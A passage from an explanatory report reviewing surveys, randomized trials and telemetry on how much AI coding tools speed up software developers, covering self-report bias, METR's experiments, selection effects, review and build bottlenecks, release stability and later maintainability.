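When developers estimate how long a task took, they may also leave out time spent waiting for the AI's answers and reading them, because they think of writing code as the job. On tasks with AI in the 2025 trial, developers spent about 13% of their time reviewing AI output and waiting for it. Burelli and colleagues cite a study by Mozannar and colleagues (2024) in which programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying an assistant's suggestions.

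In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) found signs that engineers overlook time spent checking AI-written code. They surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. By the second survey, 82% said AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. On a scale where 3 means no change, the average was only 3.15 for reviewing code and below 3 for testing. These averages are odd because somebody has to check what the AI writes.

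Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers don't always recognise this checking as reviewing or testing. Deciding whether to accept a suggestion may feel like part of writing, since it involves no formal review. Their questionnaire also had no entry for instructing the AI or redirecting it, which the engineers described at length in their written answers. If people estimate their savings by going through the familiar stages of a job, they would count the time saved in nearly every stage but leave out the new work, and so overestimate their savings. This explanation hasn't been tested directly, which would require asking developers how long they spent checking and comparing their answers with recordings.

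The new work is also tiring, because users have to put a request into words, judge the answer and decide how far to trust it, all while keeping the original problem in mind. AI can make work feel lighter and still tire the user in the same afternoon. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, 22 developers at the software company SAP rated their mental load and productivity for each task over three ordinary working days. During coding and similar work, their sense of mental load depended on how the interaction with the AI went, while their sense of productivity depended on the quality of its output. A developer who struggled through six prompts and got good code could therefore remember a tiring but productive hour, even if she would have finished sooner alone.

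Switching between ways of working with the assistant may also reduce its benefits. In the same study's controlled sessions, inline suggestions and chat each made developers more efficient and lowered their reported workload, but these benefits shrank when developers mixed the two within one task.

### Why experience doesn't correct the estimate

People expect AI to help, and they can keep believing it does even after much contrary experience. The developers in the 2025 trial were almost as optimistic after weeks of using the tools as they had been beforehand.

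Over a longer period, Vella and Blincoe found that 84% of engineers reported higher productivity in both of their surveys. Of those who answered twice, 77% gave the same rating, and nobody moved to a negative one. But the share who said that AI had worsened their speed of feedback, mental load, or ability to concentrate without interruption rose from 14% to 27%. Engineers whose experience worsened were no more likely to lower their productivity rating. One of them said that using AI "does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process."

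Vella and Blincoe's data show that productivity ratings can stay steady while the experience of work gets worse, but not that the ratings are wrong. Stubborn optimism would keep ratings steady, but so would a lasting real gain. Between the surveys, 82% of the engineers changed the set of tools they used, and the newer tools may have been better. The study also included only people who were using AI at the time, so it missed anyone who had given it up in frustration.

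Experience also does little to correct people's estimates, because they have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. A METR survey of 349 technical workers, run between February and April 2026, gives an idea of how well they do this. The respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Half regularly used Claude Code, so their tools were much newer than those in most of the trials.

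METR asked respondents in three ways how AI affected the value of their work. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many equally skilled copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR designed the third question to be roughly the reverse of the first, so somebody who answered "two months" should also have answered "half". Yet the median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

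The answers correlated moderately, so people weren't guessing wildly. But they seem to have a vague sense that AI helps a lot, which they turn into a different number each time the question is rephrased. Only about a third of respondents gave answers with none of the anomalies METR looked for. The most common anomaly was shares of working time that added up to an impossible total. METR dropped ten of the original 359 responses because they had so many problems.

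### Speed and value

METR also asked respondents about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was 3 times, well above the 1.4 to 2 times they gave for value. The difference needn't come from bad judgement, as an invented case shows.

Suppose our programmer spends an hour with her assistant building a dashboard of her team's open bugs, which would have taken her three hours by hand. Asked in a survey how much AI sped her up, she could truthfully answer "three times". But without the assistant she would never have built the dashboard, because she had better uses for three hours. If it is worth as much to her team as 1.5 hours of her usual bug-fixing, then AI made her hour 1.5 times as valuable. The team gained the equivalent of half an hour of her usual work, although she built the dashboard two hours faster than she could have by hand.

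The two measures also differ over a week. If she spends 10 of her 40 hours on jobs like the dashboard and AI makes no difference to the other 30, her speed gain is (10 × 3 + 30) / 40, or 1.5 times. Her gain in value is (10 × 1.5 + 30) / 40, or about 1.13 times. An employer who hears "1.5 times faster" and expects 50% more from her will be disappointed, even though she measured her time accurately. If the dashboard were worth only half an hour of bug-fixing, she would have wasted half an hour by building it, even at three times the speed.

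The cause is substitution. AI saves much more time on some tasks than on others, so people do more of the tasks it speeds up most, including many that weren't worth doing before. This mattered less in the 2025 trial because developers listed their tasks before learning whether they could use AI. A question about speed can also miss gains in value, for example when AI lets someone do important work that she couldn't have done without it. METR expected speed gains to exceed value gains on balance and was surprised that the difference wasn't larger.

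We can't tell from the survey whether these figures are right. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People with strong opinions about AI, or unusual ways of using it, may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. METR warns that the results "are not necessarily grounded in reality", and cites the overestimate in its own trial as a reason to doubt them.

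Two details add to that doubt. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees also reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the usual overestimate, or corrected too much. Their work may also suit AI less well. If knowing about the trial did lower their answers, that again suggests that self-reports depend heavily on expectations.

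Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. In March 2025, the trial's developers were slower with AI. The respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimate may have been right, but they were looking back a year and had never been able to compare their work with and without AI.

### What self-reports are good for

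Self-reports are the best evidence about some things, such as whether work is enjoyable or frustrating, which logs don't record. Vella and Blincoe could learn that the engineers' concentration was suffering only from the engineers. People can also say which tasks they give to AI, where it lets them down and what they check, and researchers can use those answers to decide what to measure.

Surveys are also cheap and quick, and a company can run one on work it would never open to an outside experiment. Trials take so long that the tools have often changed before the results appear. If researchers ask the same people the same questions every few months, constant overoptimism would distort every round by a similar amount, so a rise in the answers would still be informative even if their level was inaccurate. This fails if the bias changes, as it might when people hear more about AI or move from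 autocomplete to agents.

METR advises companies to ask about value, define it carefully, and survey managers or staff who study productivity rather than the people who use the tools for their work. Managers see more of the finished work, though nobody has yet shown that their estimates are more accurate. When asked how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep AI for that month, the median respondent said 29%, but some named more than their whole estimated pay, and nobody had to give up anything. METR would like to repeat the question with a real chance that people lose access for a month, so that their answers have consequences.

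## Later trials with newer tools, and why clean comparisons became hard

Self-reports can't settle how much time AI saves, so researchers have kept timing people at work. The results range from AI cutting the time by more than half to AI lengthening it by 19% in METR's 2025 trial. Most of these experiments gave every participant the same short task, which makes the timing simple. METR let developers bring their own work, and when it repeated the experiment with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

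### One short task, with and without AI

One of the earliest experiments found the largest of these savings. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot's general release, to write a toy web server in JavaScript. They randomly chose who could use Copilot, and everyone could search the internet as usual. They timed participants from opening the assignment until their code first passed twelve automatic tests, which participants could read in advance. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had a strong reason to hurry, unlike METR's developers, who were paid by the hour.

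The group with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, against 161 minutes for the group without it, which is 55.8% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%). People usually quote this as "56% faster", which understates the result, because taking 56% less time means working more than twice as fast.

The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished, leaving out about a quarter of the participants. The four slowest finishers, who each needed more than five hours, all worked without Copilot, but the result holds without them. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. Both groups guessed that Copilot's gain was 35% on average, although the group without it had only watched a one-minute video about it. The guesses may therefore have reflected what people expected of such a tool more than their experience of using it for an hour.

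In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google timed 96 of the company's engineers on a task meant to be closer to professional work (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Each engineer received a half-built change of ten files and 474 lines and had to turn it into a service that records messages, then update the tests and get them to pass. The engineers had been at Google for at least a year and knew its systems, but they had never seen this code. The AI group could use features that complete code, adjust pasted code to fit its new surroundings, and edit a passage according to a written instruction. The other group switched these features off.

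After adjusting for other factors that affect speed, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. They cautioned that the figure might not hold for other tools or later years.

### Why the results spread so widely

The type of task explains much of the difference in results. A toy web server is a small, self-contained program with a clear specification, and models can learn from many similar ones on the internet. Google's task also had clear instructions, but the new code had to fit into a large existing system. In METR's 2025 trial, developers worked on projects about ten years old, often with unwritten requirements. AI saved 56% of the time on the web server and 21% on Google's task, but developers in METR's trial took longer with it.

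Familiarity with the code increases in the same order. The freelancers had almost no existing code to know, the Google engineers were seeing theirs for the first time, and METR's developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. An expert working without AI spends little time searching and reading, so AI has less time to save. There are hints of this within the trials too. In the 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down most on the tasks they knew best. Peng and colleagues estimated that less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot, although that pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

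Since the two factors vary together across these trials, it's hard to say which matters more. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI saves time on new code but saves less, or even slows people down, in mature projects, and that this explains most of the disagreement between studies. They add that no study in their review was designed to test this. Taken literally, the conjecture fits Google's result poorly, since AI helped engineers who were extending a huge, old codebase. It may have helped because they didn't know that part of the code. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same tasks in an old project to newcomers and to its long-standing maintainers.

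Better tools can't explain the differences between these three trials, because the oldest tool produced the biggest saving. To measure what newer tools add, researchers need to hold the people and the kind of work constant.

Some of the spread may also be ordinary variation between studies. The online reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI differs from study to study as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeated versions of METR's 2025 trial could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, with no change in the tools. This range depends mostly on the assumption, and coding trials may vary less than trials of drugs or cash transfers. Still, the possibility of such variation is a good reason not to infer a trend from two or three headline figures.

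### METR's second experiment

In August 2025 METR started a new experiment with the same basic design. Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited 47 others from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. By then, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers.

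The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones 4% less. The table applies each trial's result to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Trial | Work | Minutes with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Toy web server | 44 | 11 to 79 |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Set task in unfamiliar code | 79 | Wide |
| METR, early 2025 | Developers' own projects | 119 | 102 to 139 |
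| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | Developers' own projects | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | Developers' own projects | 96 | 85 to 109 |

The intervals for both groups in the second experiment include 100 minutes, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the change among the returning developers, because their interval overlaps the one from early 2025 only between 102 and 109 minutes. However, the ten who returned may differ from the six who didn't, and by then the returning developers had also had more time to learn the tools, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the newer models.

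The new recruits' result fits poorly with the conjecture about mature code. Their group included people from newer and smaller projects, where AI should help more if the conjecture is right, but they gained less than the returning developers. However, the two intervals overlap heavily, and METR didn't set out to compare old projects with new ones.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) described these data as an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. They thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but they based that partly on conversations with participants. They considered the data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

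### The tasks that never entered the study

METR's main worry was a selection effect. More and more developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. The developers most convinced of AI's value were therefore the most likely to stay out. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

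In the 2025 trial, developers listed their tasks before the random assignment, so they couldn't choose tasks to suit the result. They could still leave tasks off the list, and randomization can't correct for those omissions.

Suppose our programmer has ten bugs that would each take her an hour to fix by hand. AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the other five. Fixing all ten by hand would take 600 minutes. With AI, they would take 5 × 30 + 5 × 60 = 450 minutes, which is 25% less.

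Now she joins a trial. She doesn't want to do any of the first five bugs by hand, so she holds back three of them and submits the remaining seven. By hand, those seven would take 420 minutes. With AI they would take 2 × 30 + 5 × 60 = 360 minutes, a saving of about 14%. The coin toss has worked, and 14% is correct for the bugs she submitted, but it understates the saving across her whole week. Recruiting a thousand programmers who behave as she does would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

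More generally, let h be the share of tasks that AI helps with, s the saving on those tasks, and w the share of them that she withholds. If all the tasks take equally long by hand, then:

measured saving = s × h × (1 − w) / (1 − h × w)

In the example, s and h are both 0.5 and w is 0.6, so the measured saving is 0.1 / 0.7, or 14%. If she withholds all five, the measured saving falls to zero, even though AI still saves her a quarter of her working time.

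Withholding tasks biases the measured saving downwards only if developers can tell which tasks AI would help with. If they held back tasks that only seemed suited to AI, the measured saving could be about right, or even too high. In the 2025 trial, developers badly overestimated the average effect, but AI did best on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings. The tasks withheld in the second experiment were therefore probably better suited to AI than the submitted ones, even if developers overestimated the difference.

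The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Someone who dislikes working without AI may do it for $150 an hour but not for $50. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the bigger cause, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The true saving may be larger than the measured one, but METR notes that the selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), is the most thorough public attempt to estimate the true saving. TFD estimated a saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained the most saved about 25%.

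TFD then supposed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing tasks benefited more by about 7 points, the gap between those two kinds of task. This adjustment raises the saving from 6% to about 10% for the whole sample, and to nearly 29% for the top developer. TFD took the midpoint, roughly 20%.

That figure is deliberately high. It gives the most successful developer as much weight as everyone else combined, and TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after experimenting because it produced a larger difference between tasks. TFD offers the figure only to explore the possible effect of selection. No reanalysis can recover the times of tasks that nobody did. If the missing tasks were like the one that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, even 20% could be too low.

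### Unfinished tasks, background agents and a moving baseline

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. The tasks people abandon tend to be long and unpleasant. If these drop out of only the no-AI group, the average time for the remaining no-AI tasks is too low, and AI looks less useful than it is. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, developers left about equal numbers of tasks unfinished in each group.

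Coding agents also make it unclear how much time a developer spent on a task. Say our programmer gives a bug to an agent, which works on it for 40 minutes. She spends ten of those minutes instructing it and checking the result, and the other 30 fixing a different bug. She could log the ten minutes she worked on the first bug or the 40 it took to finish. If fixing it by hand would have taken her 40 minutes, the agent saved 75% of the time by the first measure and none by the second. Logging 40 minutes would also count the same half hour towards both bugs. Some developers told METR that they found it hard to report their time for this reason, and METR regards the times of people who ran several agents at once as unreliable.

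Developers also reported that their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in code quality or the amount of testing and documentation. Some had started choosing different kinds of tasks to suit their agents. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing tasks, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. Extra documentation makes a task with AI take longer, but sloppier code could make it take less time.

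As Nate Rush pointed out after the 2025 trial, AI looks more useful if developers' unaided skills have faded. The essay *cyborg evals* argues that almost all software engineers are already much slower without language models than engineers used to be. As an illustration, it supposes that a task that took eight hours in 2024 would now take 20 without AI. If our programmer needs five hours for that task with AI, she saves 75% of the time it would take her by hand today, but only about 38% of the time it would have taken in 2024.

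The 20 hours is invented, and the essay doesn't establish how much slower anyone has become. Still, the right baseline depends on the question. An employer thinking of cancelling its AI subscriptions next month needs the 75%, while someone who wants to know how much faster software gets written because AI exists needs the 38%. METR says its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. If their unaided speed has dropped, that applies only to the employer's question, because comparing them with their former selves would give a smaller saving.

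### Other ways to run the comparison

METR has listed several designs it might use instead. One is a shorter, more intense experiment, possibly with better pay, since people may accept a week without AI more readily than months without it. Another is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either always with AI or always without it. Our programmer would then have no reason to hold back particular bugs, because the coin toss would apply to all her work, but she would have a stronger reason not to join. The results would also be less precise, because some programmers are far faster than others and researchers could no longer compare each person with herself.

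Researchers could also go back to setting the tasks themselves, as Peng and colleagues did. Participants then can't hold back the tasks that AI does best, but the work is less realistic, and they can still secretly break the rules. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of a coding agent, left out a group without AI, partly because participants in such groups often use ChatGPT anyway. In the trial, 54 computer science students spent up to 50 minutes building a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. About half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others had to write the program themselves, with a chatbot that would only explain syntax or give generic snippets of up to five lines.

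The agent group finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements, as expected from earlier trials on small new programs. Beginners with the agent scored about as well as more skilled students. But the agent group's advantage mostly disappeared when everyone had to extend their game without the agent, and the group understood its own code less well. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast agents are in late 2026. We also can't tell from the trial how much faster either group was than students with no help.

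Another online essay, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a cheaper approach that times people only with AI. Someone estimates how long each task in a fixed set would have taken a programmer without AI, and an engineer then does the tasks with the latest agent. One example is a simple JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours for a programmer in 2022. The essay estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each with the agent would cost around $10,000 for every new model. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the baseline would stay in 2022, so fading skills couldn't distort it.

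The estimate is weak because the 80 hours is a guess. If the true figure is 40, the calculated speed-up is twice what it should be. This error matters less when comparing one model with the next, because it inflates both results by the same factor.

In a related attempt, Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code to see whether the transcripts could put an upper bound on the productivity gain, according to METR's *Notes*. The transcripts show what the agent did, so developers don't have to remember it, but not how long the same work would have taken by hand. They also include jobs that would never have been done without AI, like our programmer's dashboard, and counting the full time such jobs would have taken by hand exaggerates the gain.

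METR's November 2026 pilot gave everyone the same task and access to AI, but varied the model. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.8 times from how quickly people using Claude Fable 5 matched what people using the older Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight hours.

The eight hours counted only active human work, which avoids the problem of agents running in the background. Nobody had to give up AI, so people who refuse to work without it had no reason to stay away, and METR set the task, so participants couldn't choose one that suited their tools. But the pilot used only one task, and the result may depend on the eight-hour cutoff. The first improvements to a slow program are often easy and later ones harder, so comparing the two groups after two hours might have given a different ratio.

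The pilot had no group that worked without AI, so the 1.8 speed-up from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 can't be turned into a total saving from AI. If the speed-ups multiply, people with Fable 5 would work 1.8 times as fast on this task as people without AI if Opus 4.6 makes no difference, and 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 doubles their speed. If Opus 4.6 slows people down enough, those with Fable 5 could even be slower than people without AI.

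Researchers can also use unplanned interruptions in access to a model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to compare the same developers with and without the model. Most of them fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks. The government chose the date, so the timing didn't depend on what the developers were working on.

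Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with a control group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the control group's change from the Fable 5 users' change over the same days. This removes the effect of anything common to both groups, such as a public holiday, provided that the two groups would have changed in parallel without Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged into the project within seven days. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

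The paper's title goes further than that measurement can support. Before Fable 5 came out, the developers who later used it were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so no model could have raised the share by more than about 7 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Many developers also didn't go back to the stronger model when it returned, and they used it for only about 27% of their pull requests. Developers normally open a pull request when the code is ready to propose, so Fable 5 could have halved the time it took to write that code without changing the share that got merged.

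## From faster coding to delivered software

Writing and merging code are only two stages of producing software. The stages after writing usually take longer, and AI can leave them unchanged, speed them up, or overload them.

### One change, from writing to maintenance

Suppose our programmer fixes a fault in the page where customers pay. She works in her own copy of the project (a feature branch) and saves her progress as commits, each a bundle of related edits with a short description. When the fix seems ready, she opens a pull request. A colleague reads the code and asks for corrections, while a server builds the whole program and runs its automatic tests (continuous integration, or CI). If all goes well, somebody merges the fix into the main branch, the shared version from which the team makes its releases, and customers get it in the next one. If the fix breaks something, the team has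 to repair or withdraw it, and for years afterwards other developers will have to read and work around that code.

A queue forms wherever changes arrive faster than people or machines can process them. If a team's reviewers can read 50 changes a week and AI raises the number of new changes from 45 to 60, the team has a third more changes to merge but merges only 11% more, and the backlog grows by ten a week. Queues can also form at testing, if the servers fall behind or a broken main branch stops everyone from merging, and at release, if a security team has to approve each version.

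An essay published by O'Reilly recounts a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. She said that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, but that verification, review and security now did.

### Ten hours out of forty

Suppose coding takes up 10 hours of our programmer's 40-hour week, and AI makes her three times as fast at it. The coding now takes 3.3 hours and everything else still takes 30, so she does the week's work in 33.3 hours. That makes her 40 / 33.3, or 1.2 times, as fast overall. If AI wrote the code instantly, she would still need the other 30 hours, and the gain would stop at 1.33. In general:

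overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here p is the share of her time that goes on coding and k is how many times faster AI makes that part.

Estimates of p vary. The essay *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that put writing and testing code at 25% to 35% of software development work. It also cites Software.com, which monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median one coded for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. If p is 11%, tripling the speed of coding makes the whole process only 1.08 times as fast.

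These limits apply only if AI helps with nothing but coding. Agents can also trace the cause of a bug, read unfamiliar code and write tests, which are part of the other 30 hours. If an agent also cut those 30 hours to 20, our programmer would finish in 23.3 hours, 1.7 times as fast.

The calculation also assumes that she spends the saved time finishing changes. Suppose she normally completes five a week, each taking two hours of coding and six hours of other work. If AI cuts the coding to 40 minutes, she could complete six. But because coding is now the quick part, she may instead use the 6.7 hours she saved to draft ten more changes. She would then have written three times as much code that week but still delivered only five finished changes.

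### What 100,000 developers shipped

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain from stage to stage by combining the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used GitHub Copilot. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI by 2025 may have been using it privately. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

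| Stage | Autocomplete (2022) | Agents working alongside the developer (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding agents that work unattended brings the combined increase to 180% for commits and 30% for releases.

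These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. With agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like full-time professionals.

The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and people may install a new tool just as they are getting busy. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, was associated with a 23% increase. Busyness could therefore explain some of the rise in commits with agents, but not most of it. The rise in releases is less certain, because it was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for both Copilot's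 agent mode and OpenAI's Codex.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as reviewing. What matters most is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one can stand in for the other. At zero they work like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without extra review. Above one, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce review. An elasticity of 0.25 fits their data, and at that value the model gives:

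gain at the next stage = [θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

A is the factor by which AI raises the output of the earlier stage, and θ is how heavily the next stage depends on that output rather than on effort. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The formula holds effort at the later stages fixed, although developers would move some time from writing to reviewing. The 0.25 comes from the same shrinking gains that the model explains, so it summarizes them well but doesn't independently test the model.

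The number of releases is an imperfect measure of delivery too, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. So Demirer and colleagues also looked at what people used. The number of new apps released has risen since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. These figures exclude software that companies write for their own use.

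### When merged changes are a bad measure

Companies often judge AI by how many changes their developers merge. The best experimental evidence on this measure comes from Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. In three experiments, Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company each gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that suggested code completions. Across all 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks, measured in pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

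Even with random assignment, though, the number of pull requests doesn't measure their value, and AI can inflate that number by splitting one job into several. Lines of code are a worse measure, since a good fix sometimes deletes more than it adds.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while their companies' delivery measures stayed flat, according to its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. The average pull request also grew by 154%, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, which reports on the same research. Together, the increases in the number and size of pull requests amount to roughly five times as much changed code for 21% more tasks. That code had to be reviewed, and review time rose by 91%. Michels and colleagues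 cite telemetry from teams in which review time rose by 441%. None of these teams adopted AI at random, so some of them may have been growing fast anyway.

Splitting work into smaller pieces does not fully explain the higher counts. *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, from DX, which sells measurement tools, describes an analysis in which AI use was associated with more pull requests even after the researchers checked for splitting and for a shift to easier work. The association was strongest for pull requests that touched seven or more files.

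A more likely explanation is that AI makes more work worth starting. In a late 2025 survey summarized in the O'Reilly essay, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% gain in productivity. The company's pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%. But 27% of the work the engineers did with Claude would not have happened without it. Some of that work, like our programmer's dashboard, may not be worth much, and all of it takes up reviewers' time.

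In principle, a large enough increase in code output can be a sign of wasted code. A reader of an essay by Kwa on Anthropic's code output worked out the limit for a team that spends half its time on work other than coding. If each finished product needs a fixed amount of code and of other work, and the team wastes no code, its code output can at most double. Our programmer spends three quarters of her time on other work, so her code output can rise by at most a third. If she writes three times as much code, either AI has also sped up her other work or much of the new code isn't becoming finished products at the old rate.

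### Builds and releases

CircleCI runs automatic builds and tests for other companies, so it can see what happens between the pull request and the main branch. It also profits from the idea that testing is the bottleneck. Early in 2026 it analysed 28 million workflows, each an automatic run of a project's checks. The O'Reilly essay reports that the number of workflows had risen by 59%, but the median team was getting 7% less through its main branch. The share of builds that succeeded had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A few very active teams can raise the total without affecting the median, so queues don't explain the whole gap between 59% and −7%.

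*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from CircleCI's own newsletter, Confident Commit, covers 22 million workflows from August. Builds on the main branch were succeeding more often again, and developers were repairing broken ones sooner, but most teams were not shipping any faster. The number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had risen by 40% since the first quarter, which suggests that developers were starting more pieces of work at once. CircleCI argues that they now lack the time and attention to finish them all, much as our programmer does with her fifteen drafts.

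DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people who build software about how their organizations deliver it. It distinguishes throughput, meaning how much a team releases and how quickly, from instability, meaning how often a release goes wrong and needs repair. In DORA's 2024 report, a rise of 25 percentage points in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. In *DORA 2025*, which surveyed nearly 5,000 people, Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, reports that AI use was associated with higher throughput, but often with lower stability. He told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve before stability. The findings rely on self-reports, and the organizations weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

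DORA published another report in May 2026 on whether AI pays for itself. According to DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026), the report describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months, followed by gains. In the report's model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026).

Whether a higher failure rate matters depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose a team goes from 100 changes a month to 125. Failures rise by half, from 5 to 7.5, while successful changes rise from 95 to 117.5, so the team gains nine good changes for every extra failure. That is an excellent trade if a failure means ten minutes spent undoing a release, but it may not be if customers can't make payments for an afternoon.

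The same essay gives far more alarming figures, with incidents per pull request up 242% and monthly incidents up nearly 60%. Both can describe the same teams only if those teams were merging fewer than half as many pull requests as before, which is hard to reconcile with rising throughput. The two figures probably come from different groups or use different definitions, so basing an estimate on either would be unwise.

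Companies can also widen the bottleneck. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo faulty releases to handle the higher volume. The doubling is a count of merged changes, so it has the same faults as other such counts.

### Editing the code later

AI could also speed up delivery now but slow it down later, if the code it helps write is harder to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The researchers published their plan before collecting the data, so they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results.

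In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. The researchers timed them and scored the code with a tool that deducts points for more than 25 kinds of bad structure.

The second group took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the program they received had been written with AI. Borg and colleagues concluded that any benefit from the earlier use of AI was at most small and very uncertain, and they saw no consistent sign of harm. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower with AI, though that comparison was not randomized.

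The result is reassuring about a single feature edited once by a developer who didn't write it. It can't rule out damage that builds up over hundreds of changes, such as a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its code. The experiment ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common, when developers probably still read most of the code they accepted. Even if each line written with AI is as easy to change as one written without it, a team that merges five times as much code has far more to maintain.

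### Payroll and company records

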